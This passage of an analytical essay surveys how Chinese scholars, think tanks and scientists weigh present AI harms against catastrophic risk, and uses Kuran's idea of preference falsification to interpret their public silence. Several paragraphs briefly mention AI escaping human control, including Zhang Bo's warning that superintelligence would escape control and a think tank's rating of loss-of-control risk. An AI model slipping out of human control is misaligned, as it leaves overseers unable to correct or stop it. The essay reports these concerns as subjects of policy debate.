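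The group also raises questions about power, such as who controls data and computing capacity, and who gains or loses from automation. But a table in the report sorts ethical issues by their effect on innovation, with the aim of making China a leading power in science and technology. It lists justice and social divides as "unfavourable to innovation", and privacy and value alignment as problems that engineers can solve. The group classifies justice this way because justice involves conflicts that code can't remove, and it recommends caution. Harms critics in the West would still dislike seeing justice listed as an obstacle, and risk advocates would dislike seeing alignment treated as ordinary engineering.

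### What 262 articles discuss

Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, reviewed 262 articles from leading Chinese social science journals, nearly all published in 2019 and 2020. The most common concerns were privacy, in 99 articles, and equality, in 95. The threat to human agency came third, in 88. This category included whether a machine could be a moral agent and what would happen if AI surpassed people. Unemployment appeared in 41.

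Zhu describes one group of Chinese scholars who want to regulate current systems and another who write about future general intelligence or superintelligence. These two sets of interests are much like those in the West. But the fundamental clash Zhu reports is within the second group. Some want human beings to remain at the centre of ethics, while others, including Bing Song, prefer a less human-centred view.

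Zeng Yi favours a less human-centred approach. He has called human-centred principles "somewhat short-sighted" and suggested including "harmonious symbiosis" in a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics. Several Asian and African representatives approved, but others rejected the wording, and the final text calls for "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Xia's idea of value symbiosis belongs to the same debate, which has little to do with whether concern about catastrophe draws attention away from discrimination.

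Zhu's review makes it unlikely that Chinese journals were full of attacks on other scholars, but its sample is too small to show that they had fewer than Western journals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 26 confrontational papers among 1,775 from the main Western ethics conferences, or about 1.5%. At that rate, Zhu's 262 Chinese articles would contain about four. Zhu didn't count such attacks, so a few could be in the sample without appearing in the results.

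Zhu also notes that only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences. Many of the Chinese experts who warn of catastrophe are computer scientists, so they and the ethicists may seldom read each other's work. Western researchers are similarly divided, but their division became a quarrel when both sides appealed to the public.

Zhu searched only for "AI ethics", which misses articles on governance or *anquan*, and the sample ends before ChatGPT. A newer review, by Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) of Beijing Normal University's business school, sorts ethical problems into four areas: collecting and using data, classification and prediction, AI as a worker or learning adviser, and social interaction. All four concern existing uses of AI. The review leaves out catastrophe, but that is much milder than accusing the people who study it of wasting attention.

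One philosopher, Xu Meng of Wuhan University, does criticise the harms critics' approach directly. In *Before Ethical Thoughts*, Xu calls it too harsh to judge algorithms by ethical standards first. Xu argues that bias, opacity and dependence on data are inherent defects of machine learning, so scholars should discuss them as technical problems before deciding who is morally at fault. This resembles the Western engineers' complaint that ethical demands are hard to turn into changes to a model. Xu wants more practical remedies for these defects, but doesn't call them trivial or ask scholars to study catastrophe instead.

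Several Chinese researchers work on both AI's present harms and its catastrophic risks. In *Ethics and governance of general models*, Teng, Wang and Wang (2022) discuss bias, toxic output, privacy and environmental impact, much the same problems that Timnit Gebru and her co-authors raised in "Stochastic Parrots". Two of the three worked at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, now a leading centre for Chinese research on catastrophic risk, and the third is a philosopher at Fudan.

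Gao Wen also worked on both subjects in 2021. Besides his paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, he co-wrote Liu, Yang and Gao's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (2021), which covers public trust, algorithm safety and legal responsibility. They asked for "relatively ample" room for public speech so that everyone with a stake in AI could join the discussion of its safety. A government adviser could evidently publish this request, but he and his colleagues may have asked because they thought there was too little room.

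### Which danger should come first

Experts at think tanks and laboratories disagree more directly about priorities, which the Western camps also argue about. In a November 2025 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank, ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority. According to Concordia AI, the academy considers a risk's severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control very high on severity but low on the other two. The academy still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

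The academy gave more attention to cyberattacks, a danger it could measure. It tested 15 Chinese coding models and rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. These results are a reason to deal with cyberattacks before superintelligence.

Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji, had taken a different position that February. In an essay for People's Tribune, a journal run by the People's Daily, he argued that existential risk and irreversible damage to society should be on the national security agenda, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. He also wanted an institution to coordinate safety work, possibly modelled on the American AI Safety Institute. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank,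 later gave an interview that is summarised in *AI Safety in China #23*. Li named two global dangers, the loss of control over self-learning systems and a misjudgement between great powers that leads to confrontation. In the interview, Li criticises the United States sharply but doesn't object to those who want to deal with ordinary harms first.

These differences may partly reflect where the experts work. A body under the industry ministry has reason to focus on products that companies already sell, while national security specialists routinely study unlikely disasters. Each group can defend its ranking to its own officials without trying to discredit the others. The experts may also not have been responding to one another, since the summaries don't suggest that they were.

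Legal scholars disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive AI law now, according to Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The main dispute he describes is therefore about legislation, not about which danger is real. Concordia AI reports that Zhou wants the State Council to have the power, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or use of AI systems that pose extreme risks. He also wants legislation to keep AI from unduly increasing the power of public and private bodies, a concern that many Western harms critics would share. The model law he leads would protect whistleblowers who report serious dangers or falsified safety tests.

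The scientists Logogram compared also give different answers. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 pause letter. In a 2025 interview he claimed, implausibly, that the letter had delayed the release of GPT-5, but he also said that the right response to a sharper spear is a stronger shield. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory argues that safety should advance as fast as capability. His laboratory supports a large programme of safety research, while Huang's academy has produced much less safety work.

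In 2022 Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, said scientists had expected to lose control only when machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was referring to neural networks whose behaviour nobody can fully predict or explain. He has pointed to algorithmic bias and deepfake fraud as present dangers, and has also warned that superintelligence would escape human control. In Zhang's account, biased software and runaway AI come from the same weakness, so he has little reason to set one against the other. He also has a commercial reason to emphasise both, because he is chief scientist at RealAI, a company that sells AI security products.

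Huang's idea of a shield, Zhou's idea of equal progress and Zhang's concern about existing systems could lead to an argument over whether to slow down, or whether anyone can make an intelligent machine fully obedient. Zhang thinks intelligence requires some freedom from control. Logogram found some of the scientists' ideas unclear and had the impression that they had not faced much rigorous debate. If so, the scientists may not have argued with one another enough to form camps.

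Some senior Chinese scientists also object to relying on large language models as the only path to general intelligence. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, documents their objections in research papers, public statements and government planning. Western harms critics often argue that chatbots are too limited to justify fears of superintelligence. The Chinese objections, like Mei Hong's public complaints about hype, which Fu records, could have supported a similar attack on risk advocates. Instead, they support spending on several kinds of AI research.

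### Closed meetings and scholars abroad

People who attend closed meetings seldom publish what others said there, so there is little evidence about private views. Lu's statements allow a small comparison, though a talk to a large company is only partly private. His February 2025 essay proposed adding existential risk to the national security agenda. Two months later, he told an audience at Alibaba that existential risk was more critical than national and military security, a bolder claim but one consistent with the essay.

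Neither Singer and colleagues' published account of their interviews about CnAISDA nor Graylin and colleagues' account of their conversations with company staff includes a harms critic complaining about risk advocates. This evidence is indirect, and the interviewers were asking people who run safety bodies and AI companies, while such a complaint would most likely come from a sociologist or a legal scholar.

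Huang, Zhou and Zhang are unlikely to be expressing concern about catastrophe mainly to reassure foreign governments. Most of Logogram's sources are in Chinese, and many are speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. The three may still tell officials or colleagues something different in private.

Research from abroad gives a better idea of what Chinese journals leave out. Zhu, then at the University of Turku in Finland, found that Chinese articles drew most of their examples of unethical AI from foreign companies. Google appeared 41 times and Facebook 32, but ByteDance only eight and Baidu five. Articles rarely discussed the government's use of facial recognition or its social credit systems. Zhu asked whether scholars were hiding domestic failures to avoid controversy or journals were rejecting criticism of them. Zhu also quoted a censored essay by Lao Dongyan, who wrote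 that neither the public nor the government much welcomes intellectuals who criticise society's problems.

The suppressed complaints that Zhu identifies are therefore about Chinese companies and the state. Yaqiu Wang, who also writes for readers outside China, makes similar complaints. Neither describes scholars who secretly resent the risk advocates, but Zhu's article came out before the Western clashes of 2023, and two writers can't represent thousands of Chinese researchers abroad. Essays and social media posts by those researchers since 2023 would be a much better place to look for such resentment.

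### Why silence is hard to interpret

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that what people say in public depends on the outcome they want, the rewards or punishments for what they say, and the satisfaction of speaking honestly. In a large group, one person hardly changes the outcome, so people mostly weigh the likely punishment against the discomfort of hiding their views.

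Scholars might have several reasons for not publicly criticizing risk advocates. One might think talk of extinction is nonsense but say nothing for fear that Andrew Yao's friends will review their grant applications. Another might find the talk mildly annoying but not care enough to write about it. A third might agree with Yao. None of the three would publish an attack, so their silence wouldn't show which view they held.

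Lao Dongyan kept criticising surveillance despite the serious punishment of losing posts and access to her account. Calling extinction a distraction would almost certainly be less risky for a Chinese scholar. If some scholars accept the greater risk to criticise surveillance but hardly any accept the smaller one to criticise risk advocates, the second complaint is probably less strongly felt or less common. This is only a rough inference, because a few unusually brave people are weak evidence about everyone else.

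Kuran's theory also explains how a hidden quarrel could break out suddenly. Suppose that ten scholars privately think the risk advocates are a distraction. The first will say so regardless of what anyone else does. The second and third will speak only after two others have, the fourth after three, the fifth after four, and so on up to the ninth, while the tenth never will. The first scholar speaks alone and the rest stay silent. Now suppose that the second scholar becomes a little braver and will speak after only one other has. The second then joins the first, the third joins them, and the others follow in turn until nine of the ten have spoken. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, and it implies that scholars' silence now is poor evidence that they will stay silent.

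Pressure can also make people exaggerate a concern. *AI Safety in China #20* records that Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" in April 2025, at the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. After that, a scholar who privately considered loss of control far-fetched had a reason to mention it respectfully. Some of the apparent agreement among harms critics and risk advocates may be people repeating the leadership's phrases.

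The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any silence, because a person who denies holding a view may be hiding it. Researchers need independent evidence of what people think. The list experiment that revealed weaker support for the Communist Party could be adapted to AI researchers. One randomly chosen group would see four harmless statements about AI and report only how many they agreed with. Another group would see the same four plus "warnings of extinction distract from the harm AI does now". If the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30% of researchers would hold the fifth view, although nobody could tell which ones. Asking a third group directly would show how many were willing to admit it.
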